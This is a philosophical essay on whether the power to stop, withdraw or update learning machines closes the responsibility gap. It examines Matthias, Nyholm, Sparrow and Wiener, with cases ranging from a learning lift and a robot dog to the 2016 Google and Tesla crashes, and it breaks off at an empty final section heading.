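# Does the Power to Stop or Update an Autonomous System Remove the Responsibility Gap?

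## Responsibility, control and the idea of technology as a tool

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm, blame seems called for, and no person meets the conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004) for learning machines, whose rules of behaviour come from data or experience rather than from a programmer. He argued that nobody has enough control over such machines to answer for them, and that giving them up is not a realistic option. Another philosopher, Sven Nyholm, denies that present systems create a gap, because people can stop or update them. Judging between these views requires knowing what kind of responsibility is at stake and what a person must do or know to bear it.

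### Three senses of "responsible"

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) uses the example of a scientist handling a glass tube of toxin to explain causal, moral and role responsibility. In one version, a fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and several colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she is part of the chain of events that led to the deaths, but hardly anyone would want to punish her. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, and other people may rightly blame her. Role responsibility refers to the duties that come with a position, such as her duty to check the tubes for cracks, whether or not one ever breaks.

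Moral responsibility always requires causal responsibility, if "cause" is read broadly enough. A superior who orders the scientist to drop the tube is to blame for the deaths without touching it. But causing harm is not enough to make something morally responsible, as the example of the fly shows. Role responsibility is also connected with blame, because a person who neglects the duties of her position can fairly be blamed for it. Moral responsibility here means only being a fair target for blame. Punishment need not follow, and the wrong may be too small to deserve any.

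The dispute about machines concerns only moral responsibility. People build and switch on the machines, so they always bear some causal responsibility. Lauwaert and Oimann think that a machine's autonomy adds to its developers' duties, because developers who cannot predict a system's exact decisions have to think harder in advance about what could go wrong.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually say a person must meet two conditions to deserve praise or blame for an action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires that she had suitable control over what happened, and the knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts and risks.

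Much depends on what "suitable" means. On one standard view, a person has control if she could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes Harry Frankfurt's well-known counterexample from 1969, in which Black wants Jones to perform some action and can make him do so by intervening in his deliberations. Jones decides on the action by himself, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that the story works only if Black can tell in advance what Jones will do, and that this relies on an unstated assumption about determinism. Frankfurt concluded that the actual causes of an action matter more than the alternatives to it. If he is right, it is not obvious that a power to intervene that someone held but never used, like Black's, is the sort of control that responsibility needs.

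The encyclopedia illustrates the knowledge condition with a man called John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, blaming him seems unfair. It no longer seems unfair if a sign above the button read "Caution: activates treadmill" and he did not bother to look at it. Most philosophers hold that this kind of ignorance does not excuse him. The blame for Mary's injury traces back to an earlier moment, when John could easily have found out what the button did and had a duty to do so. Lauwaert and Oimann say the same of a driver who runs a red light and pleads that she never knew the rule, because knowing it is part of a driver's role.

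Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, think that this reasoning would excuse many people whom common sense condemns. John is to blame for ignoring the sign only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. If he did not know, his blame has to be traced to some earlier act that he knew was wrong. Those who reject this argument answer that the awareness need not be so explicit, or that being able to find out is enough.

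Views differ on how exactly a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. On a strict view, John must have believed that Mary might break an arm. On a looser one, he need only have believed that somebody might get hurt. Someone who puts a learning machine to work can seldom foresee the particular accident but can often foresee the kind, so users and makers have an excuse far more often on the strict view. Lauwaert and Oimann take the looser view. Users know, or ought to know, that an autonomous weapon may kill civilians and that a self-driving car may hit a cyclist.

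What people ought to know also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of a programmer who released an early computer worm, a self-copying program, onto the internet as an experiment. It multiplied much faster than he had expected and got out of control. Nobody would accept his failure to foresee this as an excuse today, but hardly anyone had dealt with a worm at the time, so one can fairly ask whether he was negligent at all.

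### What a gap is, and what it is not

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that several different shortfalls are called responsibility gaps. For instance, a doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis that a program produced, or a public agency may be unable to account for an automated decision. They call the gap that Matthias described a culpability gap, in which everyone involved has a legitimate excuse and so nobody is open to blame. Nyholm and Matthias disagree about this kind of gap, which is easy to confuse with more ordinary situations.

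Matthias imagines a plain accident in which a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. A sandstorm spoils the view, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss collectively through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. This differs from a responsibility gap only because nobody feels that someone ought to answer for it. A sceptic can therefore always say that an alleged gap is just an accident involving a computer, and whoever believes in the gap then has to explain why blame was called for.

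A responsibility gap also differs from a case where the culprit is unknown. If you step in chewing gum on the pavement, whoever dropped it deserves a reprimand but is long gone. Lauwaert and Oimann note that someone is guilty here, and you just don't know who. With a perfect record of events you could find out, but in a true gap you would still find nobody responsible.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of dividing responsibility when many people contributed to a harm. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate it with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. According to the British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, 193 people died. The assistant bosun, whose job it was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin, and nobody had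 checked on the doors. The ship was unstable to begin with, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. Lauwaert and Oimann see no responsibility gap here, since several people are to blame and the difficulty is working out how much blame each of them bears.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci disagree about the general point, holding that large organisations can produce culpability gaps without any learning machine, since each member may have had no reasonable way to predict or avoid the outcome. The two positions are closer than they look, because many hands leave a gap if and only if every contributor has a good excuse. We therefore have to examine each contributor's excuse, and a man who sleeps through the one task on which the ship's safety depends does not have a good one.

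The ferry case also shows why a court verdict does not settle the moral question. In 1990 the owners, P & O European Ferries, and seven individuals stood trial for manslaughter. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reported that the trial collapsed after 27 days. The judge found too little evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, and the prosecution dropped the charges against the other two. The prosecution had to show an "obvious" risk that the ship would sail with open doors and capsize, and the judge thought none of the accused had found that risk obvious before the disaster. The captain's lawyer added that the same procedures had proved safe on 60,000 crossings. The legal test was a demanding version of the knowledge condition, so one can accept the acquittals and still think that people who run ferries ought to have seen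 the danger. An inquest had earlier found that the victims were unlawfully killed, and an inquiry had criticised the company's procedures.

Under strict liability, by contrast, a manufacturer may have to pay compensation even if it did nothing wrong. Such rules can ensure that victims are compensated, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating them as a substitute for moral responsibility. When a company pays for a harm it could not have prevented, the payment closes the gap in liability but not the gap in blame.

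### Technology as a tool

According to the instrumental theory of technology, technology is a means to human ends, so people are responsible for what it does. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises a similar position defended by the philosopher Deborah Johnson. She argues that computers would do nothing if people didn't design them, install them and give them instructions, and that treating a computer as an independent agent overlooks these people.

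If the instrumental theory is true, there can be no responsibility gap. When a hammer breaks someone's thumb, only the person who swung it and perhaps its maker could be to blame. If neither did anything wrong, the injury is an accident, and we don't need a new concept for it. Anyone who believes in the gap therefore has to show that some machines differ from hammers in a way that matters for blame.

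### Four powers over a machine

Even people who think a learning machine is more than a tool accept that humans keep a good deal of power over it. Humans can decline to deploy it, stop it or take over while it is running, withdraw it from use after it has done harm, or update it. All of these except declining to deploy are forms of interference, which here means any human act that changes what a machine does. Declining to deploy does not count because the machine is not yet doing anything that could be changed.

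Declining to deploy a machine prevents all the harm it would have done, but also any good. Lauwaert and Oimann look for responsibility in the decision to deploy. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon knows roughly what can go wrong and can weigh it against the advantages. Once the weapon is in the field, though, the commander can no longer prevent the present harm by declining to deploy it.

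The power to stop a machine or take over from it can work against a harm already under way, but only if someone notices in time and is willing to act. The technician with the Mars vehicle can send a command to halt at any time, but it will arrive 20 minutes later. People may also be unwilling to intervene. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that it had mistaken for an attacking military aircraft, killing all 290 passengers. Two other warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but neither challenged the cruiser. According to *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, their captains deferred to the *Vincennes* because they assumed that, with its computerised Aegis defence system, it had information they lacked.

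Withdrawing a system after it causes harm cannot help the person already hurt, but it may prevent a great deal of further harm. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors and poor follow-up of the accident reports both played a part. Taking the machine out of service after the first overdose would have come too late for the first patient but might have spared the other five. So for every patient after the first, somebody had a power that could have prevented the overdose.

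An update made after the harm has the same limit. An update can prevent a given harm only if someone installs it beforehand, which requires them to know about the fault or at least suspect it. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of an algorithm that ignores every cover letter written by a woman. A programmer may be able to correct it, although in a system with many layers she may never find the cause. Lauwaert and Oimann conclude that if the aim is only to prevent a repetition, the repair is enough and nobody has to be a candidate for punishment. That seems right, but it doesn't support the idea that whoever can repair a machine is to blame for what it did before the repair, and if anything it suggests that being able to repair a machine is separate from being to blame for it.

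A power to interfere can come too late to prevent the harm in question, and the person who holds it may have had no reason to use it. So although such a power looks like control, which is one of the conditions for blame, it is an open question whether any of the four powers is enough to make someone responsible for what a machine has done.

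## Machines that learn without a supervisor (Matthias, 2004)

According to The Irish Times (2023), Andreas Matthias was a computer programmer before he became a philosopher. His argument for a responsibility gap is largely about what programmers can know about the machines they make, and it has seven steps.

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
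2. The operating manual of an ordinary machine lists what the machine will do in normal use. This gives the operator control, and responsibility passes to her from the manufacturer when she puts the machine to work.
3. If the machine does something that is not in the manual, the operator had no control over that, so the manufacturer is responsible instead.
4. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so no manual can list in advance everything it will do.
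5. The operator therefore lacks control over some of what the machine does. So does the manufacturer, who can't know what the machine will learn after the sale.
6. When such behaviour causes harm, nobody is justly responsible for it.
7. Not using such machines is "not a realistic option", so society has to find some way of dealing with the gap.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but his disagreement with Nyholm concerns the moral half.

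The manual need not be printed. Matthias gives the example of a candle, which comes without instructions because everybody knows how to use one and what it will do. If the owner burns his house down with it, he is fully responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode and the owner had no control over it.

This arrangement works because either the operator or the manufacturer is responsible for nearly everything the machine might do. The operator is responsible when it behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer when it has a fault. A lift that has learned a bad habit fits neither case. The manual doesn't describe the habit, but the lift has no fault in the usual sense, because the manufacturer sold it as a lift that learns.

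### Four machines

Matthias begins with a Mars vehicle that falls into a hole while a technician steers it from Earth, then changes the example so that the vehicle steers itself. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the terrain and an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When it meets similar-looking ground, it uses the estimate to decide whether to go around. The vehicle falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command that led to the fall. The programmer can say that the method was sensible, because similar terrain usually looks similar, and that he implemented it correctly. The information behind the vehicle's decision was not in the program when it left Earth.

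The self-steering vehicle shows how the programmer can lose control, but it is a poor example of a responsibility gap. In both versions the vehicle was lost and nobody was hurt, so someone who accepted the first loss as an accident might not want to blame anyone for the second.

Another example is a lift in an office tower that learns from traffic patterns to keep waiting times short. It leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer replies that the lift had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted what it would do in that situation. It may be possible to prove that the lift will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but such a proof would not rule out individual long waits along the way.

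The manufacturer's excuse is weaker than Matthias allows. A lift that minimises overall waiting time may do so by making one person wait very long, and an engineer could foresee this without knowing which person or which day. The manufacturer could have added a rule that no call goes unanswered for more than five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it failed to advertise their dangers, but he calls this "a different point". In another footnote he dismisses statistical assurances, such as that 97% of lifts work almost optimally, because they do not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. In both footnotes he assumes that the manufacturer has to foresee the particular failure. If it only has to foresee the kind of failure, as on the looser view of foresight, it loses much of its excuse.

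The lung-cancer example is a real program that looks for cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. It is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted that, as a result, it would sometimes find cancer in healthy people. Such a mistake is not immediately life-threatening, but it can cause the patient great distress and expense. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for it, because every diagnostician sometimes errs and the programmer made the less harmful kind of error more likely than the other.

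That seems right, but the reason is that the programmer foresaw the false alarms and had a good justification for allowing them, which has little to do with learning during use. Matthias adds that society decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. If so, the patient has suffered from a justified risk, much as some patients suffer side effects from a properly tested drug.

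Matthias's last example is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony had sold since 1999 as a toy and a substitute for a pet. AIBO could learn words and new ways of moving. Matthias imagines an advanced version that keeps adjusting its walk and learns that galloping saves battery power by reducing friction with the floor. It gallops around the flat, runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody.

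This example is the most convincing of the four, because a child is hurt and people would naturally look for someone to blame. But Sony would have known that small children live in flats and that a robot free to change its gait might become faster, so it could have limited the robot's speed. With both the lift and the dog, the manufacturer left the machine free to vary the thing that did the damage, although an obvious limit was available. Matthias's argument would be stronger for a machine whose dangerous behaviour nobody could have named in advance, even roughly. Such machines may well exist, since a manufacturer can't put a limit on everything, but his examples are not clear cases.

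### Why errors are unavoidable

Matthias also makes an argument that does not depend on any single example. He describes a series of programming methods, each giving the programmer less control than the one before. In a conventional program, she writes every instruction, so every error is hers and she can find and correct it. An expert system draws conclusions from a store of explicit rules. Its programmer may not know the order in which it will apply them, but she can still read the rules and change a bad one.

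The programmer loses this ability with neural networks. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. Nobody can tell from the weights what the network has learned or failed to learn, so she can only give it test inputs and watch what comes out. Genetic programming distances her further, because a process modelled on evolution writes the program for her. If the result is an agent that moves around by itself, in a flat or on the internet, she may not even see what it does. Matthias notes that she might then be unable to intervene, because she might not hear of a fault until much later.

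Errors become unavoidable with reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries different actions and adjusts itself according to the results. Matthias imagines a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts. For one week there is a conference on the 34th floor, and the lifts should learn to wait there when they are idle. When the conference ends, they have to unlearn this. The system can find out what works only by trying alternatives, and some will be worse than what it was already doing. Even if it is certain to get close to the best solution eventually, it will make mistakes on the way. Its maker can't remove these mistakes without stopping the system from learning.

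This shows that nobody can build a lift of this kind that never errs, but someone may still be to blame for some of the errors. The maker still decides what the machine may experiment with, and could let it vary where idle lifts wait but not how long it ignores a call. A maker who deliberately permits mistakes also knows that some will happen. Matthias can reply that people need these machines and that there may have been no safer kind to choose. His argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that doing without them is not a realistic option.

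### "Not a realistic option"

Matthias writes in his abstract that society must either stop using "this kind of machine" or face a responsibility gap. He means abandoning a whole class of machines, and he doesn't mention there switching off a machine that is already running. That idea comes from Roos de Jong's reply to Nyholm, *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019). In a footnote, de Jong writes that Matthias would presumably accept that a human could step in and stop the machine, but thinks there is a gap because "stopping (or not using)" learning machines is sometimes unrealistic.

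The words in brackets join two very different acts, declining to deploy a machine and interfering with it once it is running. De Jong's gloss has some basis, because the second half of Matthias's paper discusses supervision at length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also summarises his view as being that the less people can "directly control or intervene" in what computers do, the less responsible they are for those computers. But Matthias's conclusion lists the difficulty of supervising the machines separately from the difficulty of doing without them. Someone who calls an alternative unrealistic might have in mind any of three claims in his paper, and the lift is a good test of each.

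Matthias's claim that society will not give up learning machines is the one closest to the abstract's wording. He says that planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs whose workings people can verify, and that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. This is plausible as a prediction, but it is less plausible that an office tower needs a learning lift. Tall buildings had lifts long before lifts could learn, and people using an older model only wait a little longer.

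Unwillingness is also different from inability. Matthias writes that people will probably not be "able or willing" to abstain from these machines. But someone who could do without a machine and prefers to have it has made a choice, and people usually answer for their choices. Matthias could reply, correctly, that no single owner or manufacturer can make this choice for a whole society, but a building's owner can still buy an ordinary lift without society's permission. In 2023 he described an obstacle that sounds more political than technical, telling The Irish Times that anyone who wants to close the gap has to take on big firms such as Apple and Google, as well as rich people who can "afford to ignore every rule".

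Matthias also argues that there is often no expert to supervise the machine. He considers the proposal that a human pathologist should check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He answers that the cancer program exists for places without a pathologist, and that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. This is a good answer for the rural clinic, where a nurse can switch the program off but can't tell which of its diagnoses is wrong. Her power to stop it therefore doesn't help her prevent a particular false alarm.

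That is a poor answer for the lift, because nobody needs rare expertise to notice that a man on the 34th floor has been waiting a long time. Matthias says that supervision can be impossible "for economic reasons" as well as in principle, but in an office tower this only means that the owner did not think an attendant was worth the wages. The owner can answer for that decision, which may well have been reasonable given how little is usually at stake.

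The remaining claim is that no human can keep up with the machine. Sometimes the machine has information that its operator lacks, as with a car's navigation computer or a radar-based flight control system. Sometimes it works too fast and handles too many quantities for a person to control it in real time. Matthias's examples of this are the computer that runs a nuclear power plant and the one that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower.

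Suppose an engineer in the basement can cut the power to the lifts at any moment. Doing so would still leave the executive on the 34th floor. She could help him by taking over and sending a lift up by hand, but she would first have to notice one unanswered call among hundreds. By the time he complains, the meeting is over. She can then switch the system off or ask the manufacturer to correct it, which may spare the next passenger. Although she could have intervened all along, she had no real control over this harm because nothing alerted her to the need.

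Even so, an alarm that rang whenever a call went unanswered for five minutes would have alerted her in time to act. No one can follow every decision of a system that runs sixteen lifts, but a supervisor can catch a bad result without doing so. Whether people can keep up therefore depends on how quickly the harm happens. They have a much better chance of catching a half-hour wait than damage that a machine does in a second.

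Matthias needs two of these claims together. The first, that nobody can keep up with the machine, would explain why nobody could prevent the harm once the machine was running. But someone still chose to run it, and to excuse that person Matthias also needs the second claim, that doing without such machines is not a realistic option. Nyholm's reply that people can stop or update the machines addresses only the first claim.

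### Wiener and Samuel on interfering in time

The worry that people will interfere too late is much older than Matthias's paper. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) criticised the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this belief led people to assume they could always interfere with a machine and change what it was doing.

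One of Wiener's counterexamples was an IBM program that played draughts. It kept a record of earlier games and used it to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. He concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers.

Wiener's point about timing is more important here. People who want to prevent a disaster need information as well as the power to act. He compares people who lack that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, someone may have a working off switch but not know to use it until it is too late. A driver may also see a wall but react too slowly to avoid hitting it.

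Wiener attributes much of this to speed, but one of his own examples is very slow. The owner of an automatic bottle factory sets it to produce as many bottles as possible, and goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He had half a year to press the button but, like the engineer in the basement, did not know that he should.

Wiener said that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine once they have started it, they had better be quite sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". That advice suits the lift, whose owner wanted people to get to their meetings. The shortest overall waiting time is only an imitation of that goal, because it allows the lift to leave one passenger waiting for the sake of the rest. On Wiener's approach, people who cannot interfere later have a reason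 to take more care at the start, and someone who didn't take it is open to blame. Matthias can still say that even great care will not catch everything.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In an extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. His view is close to the instrumental theory of technology.

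Samuel's argument is about where a machine's goals come from. He may be right, but that would not show that anyone can stop the machine in time. The sixteen lifts only carry out their designer's instruction to keep waiting times short, yet the designer is as surprised as anyone by what happens on the 34th floor. To blame the designer, one has to show that he should have foreseen it, not only that the goal came from him.

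Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on Wiener that he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". So he thought there were human failings to blame. But in an earlier draft of the comments, he also listed a million-fold advantage in speed over the brain among the computer's merits, though that speed was what made Wiener doubt that people could interfere in time.

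### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) makes a parallel argument about weapons. He imagines an unmanned aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asks who should stand trial for the war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, and in any case they can no more answer for a machine that learns and chooses than parents can for children who have left home. The commanding officer is responsible for an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place, but Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame her for the decisions of a weapon that really does choose its own targets. Trying the aircraft would be pointless, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but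 not mature enough to bear the blame. Requiring a human to approve each attack would solve the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat becomes too fast for human decisions and enemies learn to jam the radio links. Since a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use these weapons, which is the option Matthias calls unrealistic. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. This would give the victims' families someone to hold to account, but a general does nothing wrong by volunteering to answer for an attack, so it is doubtful that he deserves blame for it.

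### Learning before release

Matthias predicted in 2004 that useful machines would have to learn during operation, so training and use would no longer be clearly separate. With the large language models behind chatbots, however, the company generally trains the model before releasing it, and the weights normally stay fixed until the company releases a new version. The model can still respond to what a user wrote earlier in the conversation, and some products also store notes about the user. Other systems, such as those that recommend videos, may retrain much more often on what their users do.

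For a model with fixed weights, the fourth step of the argument is not true as stated, because the machine does not rewrite its own rules after the sale. The company can't use the lift manufacturer's excuse that the product changed once it was in the building. It can test the same weights that the public will use, and somebody has to decide that each version is good enough to release, including any later version that behaves badly.

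The company still can't write a complete manual. Matthias's point about neural networks applies whether or not they go on learning, because testers can try only some of the inputs that users will think of and can't work out the rest of the behaviour from the weights. In this respect, a chatbot is more like the cancer program than the lift. If a gap remains, it comes from the difficulty of understanding the machine, which the company knows about when it releases the model. The same difficulty affects updates. The programmer of an expert system can find the bad rule and rewrite it, but a company that retrains a neural network has to test it all over again to find out whether the fault is gone and whether retraining has introduced a new one.

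## Cars that people supervise and update (Nyholm, 2017)

Companies usually keep monitoring and changing their machines after release. Sven Nyholm thinks this is one reason why today's machines leave no responsibility gap. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), he argues that automated cars and military robots pursue goals that people have given them, under the supervision of people who can stop or update them, and that these people are therefore responsible for what the machines do. He is mainly replying to Sparrow and to philosophers who write about car crashes, but his argument bears equally on Matthias, whom he doesn't cite.

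### Two crashes in 2016

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars was about to turn right off El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. It had pulled over to the kerb when it detected sandbags around a storm drain in its path. It stopped, waited for some vehicles to pass, then edged back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and touched the side of a bus passing at 15 mph. Nobody was hurt. The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would give way, and the test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same.

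In a monthly report in Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), Google wrote that "we clearly bear some responsibility", because there would have been no collision if its car hadn't moved. That reason alone shows only causal responsibility, and it applies equally to the bus. A better reason is that the car seems to have been at the kerb because of a recent update. According to the report, Google had begun several weeks earlier to give its cars the ability to hug the right-hand side of a wide lane before a turn, as human drivers do, so that traffic could pass on the left. After the crash, Google ran thousands of variations on the incident in a simulator and changed the software again, so that its cars would treat buses as less likely to give way.

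The other crash killed Joshua Brown on 7 May 2016. He was driving a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed. A lorry coming the other way turned left across the road, and the car went under its trailer. In a statement of 30 June, which WRAL TechWire reprinted in full, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky.

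Nyholm quotes Tesla as saying that the customer is "always in control and responsible". In the reprinted statement, drivers who activate Autopilot instead see a message that "you need to maintain control and responsibility for your vehicle". Business Insider quotes an earlier Tesla statement that is closer to Nyholm's version and describes the driver as "still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car". The difference matters because telling a driver to keep control gives him a duty but doesn't show that he had control when the lorry turned.

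Brown probably did have control, at least in the sense that he had time to brake. According to *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, the trailer should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds. He neither braked nor steered. His last recorded action, less than two minutes before the crash, was to raise the set speed to 74 mph. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the National Transportation Safety Board faulted both drivers. The lorry driver had failed to give way, and Brown was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. The board added that the car's design contributed by allowing him to disengage from driving for so long.

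Tesla itself could disable or update Autopilot. In July 2016 its head, Elon Musk, said that the company wouldn't disable the system and that owners needed more education about it (*Tesla won't disable Autopilot despite accidents*, 2016). Two months later he announced a software update that would rely more on radar and less on cameras. *Tesla says it's improving Autopilot by boosting radar* (Fowler, 2016) reported that he thought the update would probably have prevented the crash. The update also disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver kept ignoring warnings to hold the wheel.

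It is less clear whether Tesla could have made these changes before May. Musk said he had wanted the radar improvements since the previous year, but people had told him they were technically impossible, and the company had spent the past few months questioning that assumption. If the obstacles were real, Tesla had no power to save Brown in this way, though perhaps it did if more effort a year earlier would have removed them. The update came four months after the crash, which is consistent with either possibility. Nyholm sees Tesla's promise to improve the car as an admission, in a way, that its product may have partly caused the death, though Tesla denied that it was responsible in any further sense.

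### What kind of agent a car is

Nyholm thinks worries about a responsibility gap depend on treating machines as agents that act independently. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, for example, think it is unfair to blame individual users of automated cars, because accidents are too rare for anyone to stay alert enough to prevent them. They would make all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. Nyholm replies that many people would not find this enough. It might leave what John Danaher calls a retribution gap, a wish to punish someone for a machine's harm when nobody deserves the punishment.

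Nyholm agrees that automated cars are agents of some kind. To find out what kind, he looks at which functions they can perform and sets aside the question of whether they have intentions. He describes four levels of agency, from the least to the most demanding:

- *Basic agency* means pursuing a goal in a way that responds to one's surroundings. Nyholm borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
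- *Principled agency* means pursuing a goal within rules. A footballer tries to score but doesn't pick up the ball.
- *Supervised agency* means pursuing a goal under rules while an authority can stop the agent or take over. A referee has this authority over the footballer.
- *Responsible agency* means pursuing a goal under rules while being able to understand criticism, and either defend what one is doing or change it. People who can do this owe each other reasons and can't simply order each other about.

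An automated car uses its sensors to find its way to a destination, so it has basic agency, at least in traffic. Engineers program it to follow traffic rules, so it also has principled agency. Its agency is supervised because people can overrule it. The person inside can take over, and the engineers monitor its performance and update it. But the car can't discuss the reasons for and against what it does, so it isn't a responsible agent. Nyholm puts small children at the same level, although a child can pursue goals in many more areas of life.

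The engineers may not fit this description, because an update made after a crash can only prevent later ones. Similarly, a football official who could only rewrite the rules for next season would not be refereeing today's match.

### Raking leaves and robbing a bank

Supervision alone does not make an action a joint one. A child who plays while her parents keep an eye on her is acting on her own, because playing was her idea. But if a parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, Nyholm says that they are acting together because the parent set the goal, even if the child does most of the work.

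The passenger, not the automated car, decides to go to the grocery store, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car should drive. Nyholm concludes that the car, like the child with the rake, is collaborating with people who have authority over it. The philosopher Sebastian Köhler objects to calling this collaboration.

Nyholm uses the example of an adult and a child robbing a bank to work out who is responsible within a collaboration. The robbery is the adult's idea. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible, because he started and managed the robbery and, unlike the child, is a responsible agent.

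Nyholm then replaces the child with a machine. If someone travels in a self-driving car, supervises it and would take over if necessary, Nyholm thinks that this person is responsible, much as Tesla said. But if the car's makers monitor it and regularly update it to suit their own judgement of how it should drive, the responsibility seems to lie mainly with them, as Google accepted.

Nyholm's military examples work the same way. If commanders set a robot's goals and will stop using it when it fails to achieve them, the commanders are responsible. If engineers also watch whether the commanders are satisfied and update the robot accordingly, we have to ask which of these people are most responsible. There might be a real gap if a robot appeared on the battlefield by magic and joined the fighting, but engineers and commanders put actual robots there. Nyholm also cites the Defense Science Board,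 which advises the American military and wrote in a 2012 report that there are "no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". The comparison leaves out Sparrow's worry that a robot, unlike a soldier, cannot stand trial for a war crime.

Responsibility is also easier to assign in the bank robbery than in any of the machine cases, because the adult wants the robbery to happen, whereas nobody at Google wanted to hit a bus. A closer comparison would be a child who is raking leaves, as her father told her to, and suddenly hits a playmate with the rake, which was no part of the task. Before blaming her father, we would want to know whether she had done this before and whether he had time to grab the rake. The commanders' power to stop using the robot does not show that they had time to prevent the harm, because they might use that power only after the robot had attacked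 the wrong village.

### Five questions for finding the responsible person

Nyholm doesn't try to say exactly how people should divide responsibility. Instead he proposes five questions for finding the responsibility locus, the person or group with whom responsibility for a machine's conduct lies. For a car that is driving itself, they are:

1. Under whose supervision and control is the car operating?
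2. Who is currently able to start it, take over or at least stop it?
3. Whose preferences about driving style is it following?
4. Who is better placed to observe and monitor how it actually behaves on the road?
5. Who understands how it works, at least in broad terms?

Nyholm asks almost the same questions about military robots. He adds that ownership and people's roles matter, because not all responsibility depends on direct control.

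Responsibility for the Google crash can be traced to the company, since the test driver and the engineers both worked for it. Responsibility for the Tesla crash is harder to assign. Brown was supervising the car and could have stopped it, but it drove as Tesla had designed it to, and Tesla understood the system far better than he did. Nyholm discusses a similar case, in which a private owner decides where to go and the company determines how the car gets there. He calls the case very difficult and leaves it open, while de Jong argues that dividing control in this way can bring the responsibility gap back.

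The questions are useful for comparing people, but they can't show that any of them deserves blame. Somebody is always better placed than others to observe a machine, but that person may still not be placed well enough, like the engineer in the basement of Matthias's office tower.

### What the power to stop contributes

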